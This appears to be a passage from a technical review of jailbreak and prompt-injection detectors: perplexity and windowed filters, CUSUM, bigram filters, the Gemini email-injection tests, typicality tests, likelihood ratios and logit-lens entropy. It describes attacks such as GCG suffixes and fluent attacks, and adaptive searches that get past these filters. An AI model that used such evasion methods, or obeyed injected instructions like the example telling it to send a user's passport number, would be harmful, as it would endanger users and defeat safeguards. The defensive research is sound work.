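The penalty has much the same effect as the window length. At $\lambda = 0$, the detector classifies each token separately. When $\lambda$ is extremely large, it gives every token the same label, so it becomes a perplexity filter on the whole prompt. Hu and colleagues note that the right value depends on how long attacks tend to be.

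A 100-token prompt has $2^{100}$ possible labellings, too many to try one by one. The detector instead moves along the prompt and keeps two numbers, the lowest penalty of any labelling so far that ends in "normal" and the lowest penalty of any that ends in "attack". At each new token, it updates both by comparing the penalty for keeping the previous label with the penalty for changing it. After the last token, it takes the lower of the two numbers and traces back the choices that led to it to recover the labelling. The running time grows linearly with the length of the prompt.

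The detector often flagged the first token by mistake, because no context precedes it. Hu and colleagues therefore set that token's two probabilities equal, so its label follows the second token's.

A second version of the detector gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, by making each labelling's probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. In one example, a plain request for a plan to steal from a charity had a 0.99997 probability of containing no attack tokens. With a GCG suffix, this fell to about $10^{-27}$. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because the detector's model allows only two explanations, fluent text and random tokens. It could therefore also assign a near-certain attack probability to a harmless block of unusual symbols.

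Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 107 prompts with GCG suffixes and 107 plain requests from the same source, using the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Both versions classified every prompt correctly. The yes-or-no version found 98% of the suffix tokens. Of the tokens it flagged, 89% belonged to a suffix and the rest to the readable part of the prompt.

This is a strong result for locating suffixes, but it gives almost no information about false alarms. The prompts without suffixes were plain English requests, with no code, other languages or long documents. Even for such prompts, the true error rate could be nearly 3% despite zero errors in 107.

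In a comparison of eight scoring models, Hu and colleagues searched over 41 values of the setting $\lambda$ and 21 of the setting $\mu$, and kept the pair whose flagged spans best matched the true suffixes. For the small GPT-2, this raised the share of flagged tokens that belonged to a suffix from 89% to 99%. The search requires attacks with the position of the suffix marked, which is more labelling than a prompt-level classifier needs. The chosen settings also varied between models, with $\mu$ ranging from −2.0 for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter chat version.

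### A running sum

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) gave windows a much harder test. It used 1,012 attacks from five automated methods, several of which aim for readable suffixes. It also used 1,012 harmless prompts, selected so that their perplexities had nearly the same distribution as those of the readable attacks. This matching was designed to make whole-prompt perplexity useless, and its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models.

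Windows recovered part of the signal. With the best window length for each model, AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.91 and F1 was between 0.74 and 0.83. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.67 on this balanced set, so 0.74 is a modest gain. The best length was one token on two models, ten on three and fifteen on one. Twenty tokens was the worst length on all six models. A developer who copied the ten-token window from the 2023 test would have done reasonably well, but finding the best length for each model required labelled attacks.

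Alshaalan and Rodrigues replace the window with CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from 1954 for spotting a lasting change in a stream of measurements:

$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + Z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

Here $Z_t$ measures how far token $t$ lies above a normal level, and $k$ is an allowance that is zero in the main tests. On ordinary text, positive and negative values roughly cancel and the sum keeps returning to zero. If every token of a 20-token suffix has $Z_t = 1.5$, the sum climbs to 30, while a single spike of 6 adds only 6. The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, and takes the last time it was at zero as the point where the suffix began. (The recursion of Hu and colleagues is a close relative. The difference between its two costs is also a running sum, of surprisal above the break-even point, kept between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$.)

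Their main detector adds up entropy instead of surprisal. Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are before the next token arrives. The detector estimates the normal level from the entropies on the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions to the chatbot, so computing the score doesn't require a reference set of harmless prompts.

This detector had a higher F1 than the best window on all six models, although on Vicuna-7B the difference was only 0.001. Most of the gain seems to come from the running sum itself. On Llama-2-7B, a running sum of surprisal reached an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for a running sum of entropy and 0.74 for the best window. The entropy version also located attacks better than windows did on that model. About 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks with alarms only inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windows, depending on their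 length.

The paper accurately describes the detector as training-free, but its threshold was chosen to maximize F1 on labelled attacks. A detector for new jailbreaks has to work on unfamiliar attacks, and on those the running sum lost its advantage over windows. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one attack family and then tested on that family, the running sum had an average F1 of 0.45 to 0.49, slightly below the 0.47 to 0.51 of the best windows. All these scores are low partly because a single family supplies few attacks, while the number of harmless prompts stays the same. The comparison favours windows a little, because it uses the window length that turned out best in each test.

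Windows are especially prone to flagging harmless prompts with high perplexity. In a smaller test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the readable attacks. A 15-token window, at its best threshold for F1, flagged 99% of them, while the running sum flagged 18%. The 99% is partly an artifact of choosing the threshold by F1, because flagging everything gives a relatively high F1 when a detector can barely separate harmless prompts from attacks. On the main benchmark, the same shift to higher-perplexity harmless prompts lowered the average F1 of the best windows only from 0.77 to 0.74.

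### Perplexity from counted pairs

All the scores so far depend on a particular neural network. In the 2023 test, the plain filter flagged 11% of the AlpacaEval instructions on Vicuna but under 3% of the same instructions on Falcon. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) uses an older kind of language model, based only on counts of short token sequences, to compare attacks on different models.

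An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens, and their filter uses pairs, or bigrams. It estimates the probability of a token from how often that token followed the previous one in a large body of text:

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n) + 1}{C(w_{n-1}) + V}$$

$C$ is a count and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The added 1 prevents a pair that never occurred from getting probability zero. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and "of" occurs 9,000 times, 1,999 of them before "the". The probability of "the" after "of" is then 2,000/10,000, or 0.2. A closing bracket that never followed "of" has a probability of 1/10,000.

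The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_2 = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

If four of the pairs have probability 0.2 and three have probability 1/10,000, the score is only about 130. The score gets very high only when most of the pairs in a window are rare.

Boreiko and colleagues counted pairs in about a trillion tokens from Dolma, a public collection of training text that includes web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and code. They set the threshold at a perplexity of 38,276, which 99.9% of windows from held-out Dolma text pass. This is very lenient, because the filter rejects only windows that are less predictable than uniformly random tokens. Those would have a perplexity of 32,000, the number of tokens in the Llama 2 tokenizer they used.

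The same threshold also passed 99.9% of whole prompts in a cleaned version of Alpaca, an instruction collection with an average prompt length of about 30 tokens. A prompt of that length has 23 overlapping windows, and if they were independent, only about 98% of prompts would pass. The actual rate is probably higher because the windows overlap and because simple instructions are plainer than a mixture containing code. This result doesn't establish the pass rate for prompts of several thousand tokens.

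The score depends only on the table of counts, so a prompt gets the same value whichever model it targets, even if that model uses a different tokenizer. One threshold therefore means the same thing everywhere. The filter needs only table lookups, and a developer can see which pairs caused a rejection and where such pairs usually occur. For instance, the GCG attacks adapted to this filter on Llama2-7b used unusually many pairs typical of Reddit. (*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes an even simpler count, the number of characters per token. Tokenizers give frequent strings tokens of their own, so encoded or enciphered text tends to break into more and shorter pieces.)

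A model that predicts each token from only the one before it captures very little about language. Boreiko and colleagues tried sequences of up to six tokens, but these separated attacks from ordinary text less well, because most long sequences in ordinary text were missing from the counts too.

The threshold comes from ordinary text alone, though nobody had checked that all of this text was harmless, and most of it doesn't consist of prompts. But Boreiko and colleagues used a set of adversarial suffixes to choose the window length, and to choose perplexity over other summaries of the counts. With thresholds that passed 99.9% of ordinary text, windows of two tokens missed 54% of the suffixes, windows of four missed 16% and windows of eight missed none, so they chose eight. The filter therefore meets the second degree of label-freedom but not the third.

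The filter's errors also depend on language. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench test set to see how often the filter would reject plain text. It rejected 0.3% in English, 29% in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean. They attribute the pattern mainly to complex word forms, although the filter rejected only 1% in Russian, which they class as complex. The tokenizer may explain more of the pattern. Llama 2's vocabulary has few tokens for non-Latin scripts, so the tokenizer splits such text into small pieces that often occur together. If this is the reason, the filter might also let through gibberish in those scripts.

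The filter stopped nearly all GCG and stronger random-search attacks when the attacker did not account for it. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted both methods to the filter. The adapted random search succeeded on an average of 82% of requests across ten models, compared with 89% without the filter. On Llama2-7b, the most resistant of the Llama models, success fell from 82% to 63%.

These results contradict the optimistic conclusions of 2023. In a smaller comparison on Llama2-7b with 50 requests, attack success was 90% without a filter and 62% with each of three filters, which were the pair-count filter, a windowed filter based on the model's own perplexity, and a whole-prompt filter. The filters differed mainly in how much computation the attacker needed, which rose by about half against pair counts and roughly sevenfold against the model's own perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues argue that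 the extra computation had made the earlier filters look more robust than they were.

A stricter threshold helps. When the pair-count filter passed only 95% of ordinary text, the adapted attack rarely succeeded more than a quarter of the time on Llama2-7b. But the filter would then reject about one in twenty windows of ordinary text, and a long harmless prompt contains hundreds of windows.

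## Why fluent jailbreaks pass likelihood filters

A likelihood filter estimates how probable the wording of a prompt is, but the harm lies in what the prompt asks for. People can ask for harmful things in ordinary words, so a readable jailbreak can be as probable as a harmless prompt. In Google DeepMind's tests on its Gemini 1.5 models, perplexity filters caught most of the unreadable attacks and none of the readable ones. Researchers who model images and genomes had run into a related problem years earlier, and some of their fixes could help a little against jailbreaks.

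### From wording to intent

Suppose a harmless 60-token question has a perplexity of 20. Someone replaces two of its tokens so that it asks about something dangerous, and each new token has 4 nats more surprisal than the old one. The total surprisal rises by 8 nats, the mean by 0.13 nats per token, and the perplexity to about 23. Perplexity varies much more than that among harmless prompts. The change is clearer in a ten-token window containing both new tokens, where perplexity roughly doubles, but an unreadable suffix can raise a window's perplexity several hundredfold.

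The text around a request can also make its dangerous words easier to predict. For example, chemical names are unsurprising in a story about a chemist. A stronger scoring model doesn't solve this, because it is also better at predicting an attacker's fluent text.

Bayes' rule shows what the filter leaves out. For a prompt $x$,

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{harmful})\; p(x \mid \text{harmful})}{p(x)}$$

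A language model gives a rough estimate of the denominator $p(x)$, the probability that any user writes $x$. The filter has no estimate of the factor $p(x \mid \text{harmful})$, the probability that a user with a harmful purpose writes $x$. A low $p(x)$ is evidence of harm only if $p(x \mid \text{harmful})$ isn't just as low.

An attacker who picks tokens almost at random is about as likely to produce one string as another of the same length, so $p(x \mid \text{harmful})$ is roughly constant and the least probable prompts are the most suspicious. But if 1 in 1,000 prompts is an attack and attackers choose their words exactly as other users do, every prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack, whatever its perplexity.

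Real attacks can come close to ordinary text. In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report readable attack prompts with lower perplexity than typical harmless ones. Other attacks are fluent only on average. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found many attacks whose overall perplexity matched that of harmless prompts but which still contained improbable stretches, detectable by measuring perplexity over short windows.

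### The filter tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* tests the same perplexity filter on readable and unreadable attacks. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model retrieves while working for someone else. In the tests on early versions of Gemini 1.5, the user asks for a summary of an email that contains instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. A jailbreak instead comes from the user and targets the model's safety training, but in both cases a perplexity filter scores text that the attacker wrote.

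The plain filter scores the whole retrieved email, and the windowed filter scores its least probable window. (The paper describes both as flagging a high log-likelihood, but this must be a high negative log-likelihood, since predictable text has the higher log-likelihood.) Neither filter scores the rest of the conversation, so a long chat history can't dilute the attack's score.

Google DeepMind set the threshold using harmless emails, so it needed no attack labels. Google DeepMind then tried three automated attacks. Beam Search adds random-looking tokens to its instructions, and one example in the paper is a readable paragraph followed by about twenty unconnected words and number fragments. Actor Critic and TAP produce natural language throughout.

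| Attack | Text | Caught on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Caught on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Unreadable ending | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic | Readable | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | Readable | 0% | 0% |

These figures are for a false positive rate of 1%. Flagging 1% of emails at random would catch about 1% of attacks of any kind, so the filter did no better than chance on readable attacks.

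The exact rates for Beam Search are uncertain because they may come from very few attacks. A rate of 68.75% is what 11 detections out of 16 would give, and with 16 attacks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

Google DeepMind also tried several window lengths and found that 20 tokens worked best, whereas the test by Jain and colleagues used ten. With the 20-token window, the filter caught 81% of attacks with no false alarms on the harmless emails, and 90.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. Choosing the window length required examples of attacks, so the windowed filter does not meet the third degree of label-freedom.

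Results on Gemini 2.0 look much worse for the filter, partly because the paper uses a different measure. It reports the success rate of the best attack text that each method found, with the filter on and again set to a 1% false positive rate. For Beam Search this was 97.8%, compared with 98.6% without a defence. A filter can catch most attack texts and still score badly on this measure, because an attacker with twenty texts needs only one that passes. The measure is arguably more realistic when an attacker can reuse the same text on many victims.

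The success rate of the best Actor Critic text fell further, from 96.8% without a defence to 65.4% with the filter on. That drop doesn't fit well with the idea that the filter ignores readable attacks. But the two rates may come from different batches of attack texts, since the reported numbers of model queries differ a lot. The paper also warns that defences often performed differently on Gemini 1.5 and 2.0.

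Adapting Beam Search to the filter did not help attackers. When the search ran with the filter in place, its best text succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 97.8% for texts made without regard to the filter. The paper suggests that defences may give an automated search a poor signal to follow, even when they leave the model open to attack.

The 1% false positive rate applies only to the spam emails used here as the harmless set. Code, URLs and mathematics tend to score higher, so one threshold and one window length may not suit every topic, according to the paper. A coding assistant would need a higher threshold to let ordinary code through, which would also let through more unreadable attacks. Lowering the threshold enough to catch readable attacks would make the filter reject ordinary prose too.

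An injected instruction to send an email also has a less unusual subject than many jailbreaks. A dangerous topic might raise a jailbreak's perplexity slightly, as in the 60-token example. But the tests on fluent jailbreaks by Pratap and colleagues and by Alon and Kamfonas, like the Gemini tests, suggest that fluent attacks can pass likelihood filters.

### Foreign data can have a higher likelihood

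Likelihood filters rely on the assumption that text from an unfamiliar source gets a lower likelihood than familiar text. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the same assumption on images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found it could be badly wrong.

They trained Glow, an image model that can compute exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. The score was the mean surprisal per colour value in bits, so a lower score means a more likely image.

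| Model trained on | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The model was trained on no house numbers, yet it assigned them higher likelihoods than the kind of picture it was trained on. The gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, since each image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). The whole distribution of scores for the house numbers had shifted, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images.

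Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect in PixelCNN as in Glow. PixelCNN predicts each part of an image from the parts before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give images of animals and vehicles a higher likelihood than house numbers.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) reports that models assign high likelihood to foreign data most often when those data are "simpler" than the training data. Similarly, rows of exclamation marks and repeated sentences have low perplexity under GPT-2, so a filter that flags only high perplexity rates them as the most normal prompts.

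### Typical sets

The most likely outcome can also be a very unusual one. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone flips it 100 times, the most likely sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about 0.0027%. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a probability of 13%. In about 94% of cases, the number of heads is between 85 and 95.

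A filter that flags only improbable sequences would pass 100 heads without hesitation. Someone who knew the coin would suspect a trick.

Entropy gives a way to express that suspicion. A head has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and a tail 3.322 bits, so the expected surprisal per flip, which is the entropy of the coin, is

$$H = 0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

A sequence with 90 heads has exactly this mean surprisal, while the sequence of 100 heads has a mean of only 0.152. The typical set contains the sequences whose mean surprisal is within $\epsilon$ of the entropy. With $\epsilon = 0.16$, it contains every sequence with 85 to 95 heads and excludes the sequence of 100 heads because it is too predictable.

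Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that this explains the house-number result. An image model may give its highest density to images that it would almost never generate. For example, one model trained on clothing gave an all-black image a higher density than any other image tested, but never generated one. Their test flags a batch of $M$ inputs if

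$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right| > \epsilon$$

The entropy $H$ of a neural network has no simple formula, so the test estimates it with the mean surprisal of the training data. The threshold $\epsilon$ is a high quantile of the distances from $H$ to batches drawn repeatedly from held-out data of the same kind. Neither step uses foreign data. The test also flags scores that are too far above or below the expected value, so a developer doesn't have to decide in advance whether high or low surprisal is suspicious, a choice that developers of many other detectors make by looking at attacks.

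The results depended heavily on how many images the test could average.

| Model and training data | Foreign images | Pairs flagged | Batches of ten flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, animals and vehicles | House numbers | 42% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters (NotMNIST) | 1% | 1% |

In these experiments, the test flagged between 1% and 4% of batches of familiar images. A prompt filter has to score one prompt at a time. Averaging over the many tokens in a long prompt gives the score some of the stability of a batch, but a short prompt has too few tokens for this.

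The failure on letters matters more for jailbreaks. PixelCNN gave letters and clothing almost the same distribution of likelihoods, so no test based only on likelihood could tell them apart, even in batches of 25. More generally, Nalisnick and colleagues say that their test can fail when the typical set of the foreign source lies inside the model's. They add that a model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, so foreign data are more likely to fall within it. A language model that covers poems, recipes, code and legal questions has a large typical set, and a well-written jailbreak could easily fall inside it.

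Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. A run of 90 heads followed by 10 tails looks rigged, but its mean surprisal equals the coin's entropy, 0.469 bits per flip, so it passes a filter based on the mean. Checking the mean over ten-flip windows would reveal the tails at the end. If every tenth flip were tails instead, those windows would not reveal anything unusual, although the pattern is just as suspicious.

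A typicality test could therefore catch prompts that are too predictable, including ones that an attacker has padded with repetition. It would also flag harmless boilerplate for the same reason. It can't catch a fluent jailbreak with an ordinary level of surprisal. On the perplexity-matched benchmark of Alshaalan and Rodrigues, a two-sided threshold would have worked no better than a one-sided one. (Ganguly and colleagues also build on typicality, but they measure it by distances between prompts instead of by likelihood.)

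### Likelihood ratios

Much of a prompt's likelihood comes from features that have little to do with its content, such as common words and grammar. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to cancel these features by comparing two models:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}$$

The main model $p_\theta$ learns from the normal data. The background model $p_{\theta_0}$ learns from a copy of that data in which random changes have destroyed most of the meaningful structure but kept the general statistics. If both models predict those statistics equally well, the statistics' contribution cancels in the ratio of the main model's likelihood to the background model's, leaving the part specific to the normal data. Inputs with a low ratio count as suspicious.

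Their test closest to language used bacterial genomes, which are sequences of the letters A, C, G and T. The main model learned to predict the next letter in sequences from ten known classes of bacteria. The researchers then tried to detect 60 classes that were discovered later. Likelihood alone gave an AUROC of 0.626, partly because it depended on the proportion of letters that were G or C, which varies a great deal among bacteria and is a fairly weak sign of whether a class is new. The ratio largely removed this dependence and raised the AUROC to 0.755.

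The improvement on images was far larger. With a model trained on images of clothing, the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits rose from 0.089 with likelihood alone to 0.994 with the ratio. Likelihood alone did so poorly because it mostly reflected how much of the image was black background. Digits have a lot of black background, so they nearly always received a higher likelihood than clothing.

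The two models learned only from normal data, but Ren and colleagues used labeled anomalies to choose how much to damage the background model's training data. These anomalies came from a different source than those in the final test, such as bacteria discovered in an earlier period. The researchers found that changing 10% to 20% of the letters or pixels usually worked well, and that simulated anomalies could replace the real ones for tuning. A developer without attack examples could try that range or tune on simulated anomalies, though neither is guaranteed to work on prompts.

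For prompts, the most promising use is probably a chatbot with a narrow purpose. Suppose a bank trains one model on its customers' questions and uses a general language model as the background. The two models might give these mean surprisals, in nats per token:

| Prompt | Bank model | General model | Log ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account question | 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Account question with rare names | 3.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 |
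| Fluent role-play jailbreak | 3.3 | 3.1 | −0.2 |

The bank model's surprisal alone would rank the harmless question with rare names above the jailbreak. The ratio clearly separates the jailbreak from both questions, because the jailbreak's wording is ordinary English but not what bank customers usually write.

The ratio would flag a harmless request for a birthday poem just as readily, because it measures whether a prompt fits the service. That is useful if the bank wants its chatbot to refuse poems anyway. But a general-purpose assistant's harmless prompts already include fiction, chemistry and role-play, so the two models would be similar and most ratios would be close to zero. In the genome test, detection also tended to be worse for new bacteria that were genetically close to the known ones. Jailbreaks that imitate common kinds of requests may be harder to detect for the same reason.

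Comparing a model trained on harmful prompts with one trained on harmless prompts would address intent directly. The ratio of their likelihoods would be the factor by which Bayes' rule updates the odds that a prompt is harmful. But training the first model requires a collection of attacks, and the resulting classifier would have the usual weakness against attacks unlike those in the collection. A background model can replace the first model without any attack examples, but it approximates the unknown distribution of attacks well only if attacks resemble the background.

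### What a perfect model would still miss

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that the difficulty these repairs address would remain even if a model matched the true distribution exactly.

Part of their argument is that a distribution doesn't determine which of its members are anomalies. A detector that accepts 95% of normal data can leave out the other 5% in infinitely many ways. With a bell curve, it could leave out both tails, one tail or a thin strip through the middle. Leaving out the least dense regions is an extra assumption, even if it seems natural.

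They also show that density depends on how someone chooses to write the data down. Suppose a measurement $x$ between 0 and 1 has density 1.5 in the lower half of the range and 0.5 in the upper half. Points in the upper half look more anomalous. Now someone records the same measurements on a new scale $z = f(x)$, which stretches the lower half to cover 0 to 0.9 and squeezes the upper half into 0.9 to 1. The density changes according to

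$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Stretching the lower half by a factor of 1.8 reduces its density from 1.5 to 1.5/1.8, or about 0.83. The upper half is scaled by 0.2, so its density rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The upper half now has the higher density, although the new numbers can be converted back without any loss of information.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under weak conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can give every point the same density. A density threshold then can't separate any points, and every point passes the typicality test. They argue that an anomaly detector with unlimited data should give the same answer under any reversible change of coordinates, as an ideal classifier would.

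Their proof covers continuous data. Text consists of discrete tokens, which have probabilities instead of densities, and renaming the tokens doesn't change those probabilities. The stretching argument therefore doesn't apply directly to a perplexity filter. It is more relevant to detectors that estimate densities from hidden states, which are continuous vectors that change from layer to layer.

A likelihood filter's scores depend on whether it counts exact wordings or the requests they express. Suppose two requests are equally common, but people always phrase the first the same way and phrase the second in 1,000 equally common ways. Each wording of the second is then 1,000 times less probable than the wording of the first, so a filter that scores exact wording would treat the second request as more unusual.

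The argument about which 5% to leave out fully applies to text. Suppose a developer had a perfect model of everything users send to a chatbot, and thousands of users had copied the same jailbreak from a website. The model would correctly give that jailbreak a high probability. Removing the copies from the data would lower that probability, but someone would first have to recognize them as attacks. A newly written jailbreak could still have the same probability as a harmless story of similar length and style. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that developers need to state what prior knowledge makes something an anomaly and build it into the method. For jailbreaks, that knowledge has to include something about what the prompt asks the model to do.

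## Entropy of the predictions inside the network

A perplexity filter uses only a model's final predictions, but each earlier layer's hidden state can also be turned into a rough prediction of the next token. Nikolenko and colleagues measured how uncertain these intermediate predictions are and how that uncertainty changes over the course of a prompt. On Llama, their best score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC fell to 0.35, worse than guessing, when the harmless prompts came from a set written to match the topics of harmful ones. The score probably reflected something other than harm, possibly just prompt length.

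### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

A model normally multiplies only the final layer's hidden state by its output matrix. The logit lens, which a writer called nostalgebraist published on the forum LessWrong in 2020, applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state and skips the layers in between. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the calculation, which amounts to

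$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_t^{(\ell)})\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, and Norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. The method can work because each layer adds a correction to the hidden state it receives instead of replacing it, so the states at different layers are roughly comparable.

The logit lens can distort the predictions it reads from intermediate layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that in two older models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer that brings that layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. Training it requires ordinary text but no labels.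 Nikolenko and colleagues used the plain logit lens and list its distortions among their limitations.

### Peaked and flat predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is:

$$H_t^{(\ell)} = -\sum_{v} p_t^{(\ell)}(v)\,\log p_t^{(\ell)}(v)$$

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. A peaked prediction gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and its entropy is 0.17 nats. A flat prediction gives each token 0.25, and its entropy is 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens. For Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, the maximum is about 11.8 nats.

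Unlike surprisal, entropy doesn't depend on which token actually comes next. If one of the unlikely tokens followed the peaked prediction, its surprisal would be 4.6 nats, but the entropy would still be 0.17.

The formula that Nikolenko and colleagues give for the lens omits the normalization step. If their code omits it too, entropy also depends on the size of the hidden state. Suppose the output matrix gives the four tokens scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0. After softmax, the prediction has an entropy of 0.92 nats. Doubling the hidden state doubles the scores and lowers the entropy to 0.26 nats, although the tokens keep the same order. A trend in entropy along a prompt could then be partly due to a trend in the size of the hidden states.

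### From a trajectory to a score

The study reads eight evenly spaced layers, including the first and last. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, these are layers 0, 4, 8, 13, 17, 22, 26 and 31. At each one, a prompt of $T$ tokens gives a sequence of $T-1$ entropies, the entropy trajectory. (*Entropy-Lens* (2025) instead follows entropy from layer to layer.)

Nikolenko and colleagues summarize each trajectory with static features, such as the mean and maximum, which describe how high the entropies are, and dynamic features, which describe whether they rise or fall along the prompt. One dynamic feature is Kendall's $\tau$. It is the number of pairs of positions where entropy rises from the earlier to the later one, minus the number where it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. Spearman's $\rho$ is a similar rank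 correlation.

The third dynamic feature, monotonicity, looks only at neighbouring tokens. The main text defines it as the share of steps that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. It can differ a lot from Kendall's $\tau$:

| Entropies along the prompt | Falling steps | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 2.6, 2.7, 2.1, 1.8, 1.9 | 3 of 5 | −0.73 |
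| 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 2.5, 1.9, 1.4 | 4 of 5 | −0.20 |

The second trajectory has more falling steps, but one large rise in the middle cancels most of the overall trend.

An appendix defines monotonicity differently, as the total of all rises divided by the total of all movement up or down. In the first trajectory, the rises add up to 0.2 out of 1.5, or 13%. The reported results seem to use this definition. For the prompt "Write an email that prompts a user for their login credentials", the reported monotonicity is 0.297 and $\tau$ is −0.673. That value of $\tau$ is −37/55, which fits a trajectory of 11 entropies and therefore ten steps. A share of ten steps would be a multiple of 0.1, which 0.297 is not.

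Each feature gives one number per prompt, and the study uses that number directly as the anomaly score, so there is no classifier to train. The study doesn't set a threshold either.

### Results on three models

The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The main harmless prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary requests to an assistant, and the harmless part of WildJailbreak. Nikolenko and colleagues compared each harmful set with each harmless one, using equal numbers of prompts. The table gives the average AUROC over these six comparisons, at a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

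| Model | Layer | Monotonicity | Kendall's $\tau$ | Spearman's $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 0.941 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 0.941 | 0.752 | 0.762 |
| Gemma-7b | 19 | 0.759 | 0.796 | 0.800 |

These are good results for a single number, but they are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than the study's title suggests. The three harmful sets are mainly collections of harmful requests, and the AdvBench requests have no jailbreak text added. The study also includes no check of whether any prompt made a model comply.

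The Llama model is also an odd choice for studying jailbreaks. *PIShield* (2025), which trains classifiers to detect injected instructions, describes Llama-3.1-8B as a model without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. None of its layers worked well for that detection task, although chat-trained models had several that did. Because this Llama model hasn't been trained to refuse requests, a jailbreak has no refusal to overcome, and the entropy trend can't come from a conflict between the prompt and safety training. Nikolenko and colleagues leave tests on safety-trained models to future work.

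### How deep the signal lies

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal is strongest between roughly 50% and 85% of the way through a model and weakens at the last layer. They chose the layer 69% of the way through because it did best on average across the three models. Making that choice required labelled prompts.

For monotonicity on Llama, the choice of layer hardly mattered between layers 4 and 26. AUROC rose from 0.577 at layer 0 to 0.931 at layer 4, stayed between 0.926 and 0.947 until layer 26, and fell to 0.865 at layer 31. On Qwen it was still 0.929 at the last layer. Kendall's $\tau$ fits the claim about middle layers better. On Llama it rose from 0.604 at layer 4 to 0.842 at layer 26, and on Gemma it dropped from 0.796 at layer 19 to 0.458 at the last layer.

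*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) calibrates a different anomaly score on clean data. It finds the signal for jailbreaks in early layers and the signal for injected instructions in middle layers. A developer without attack examples therefore can't safely rely on published results to choose which layers to monitor.

Static features also do better than the study's summary suggests. On Llama, the mean entropy at the last layer has an AUROC of 0.912, higher than that of monotonicity at the same layer. On Gemma, the maximum entropy reaches 0.860, more than any of the three dynamic features reaches at any layer.

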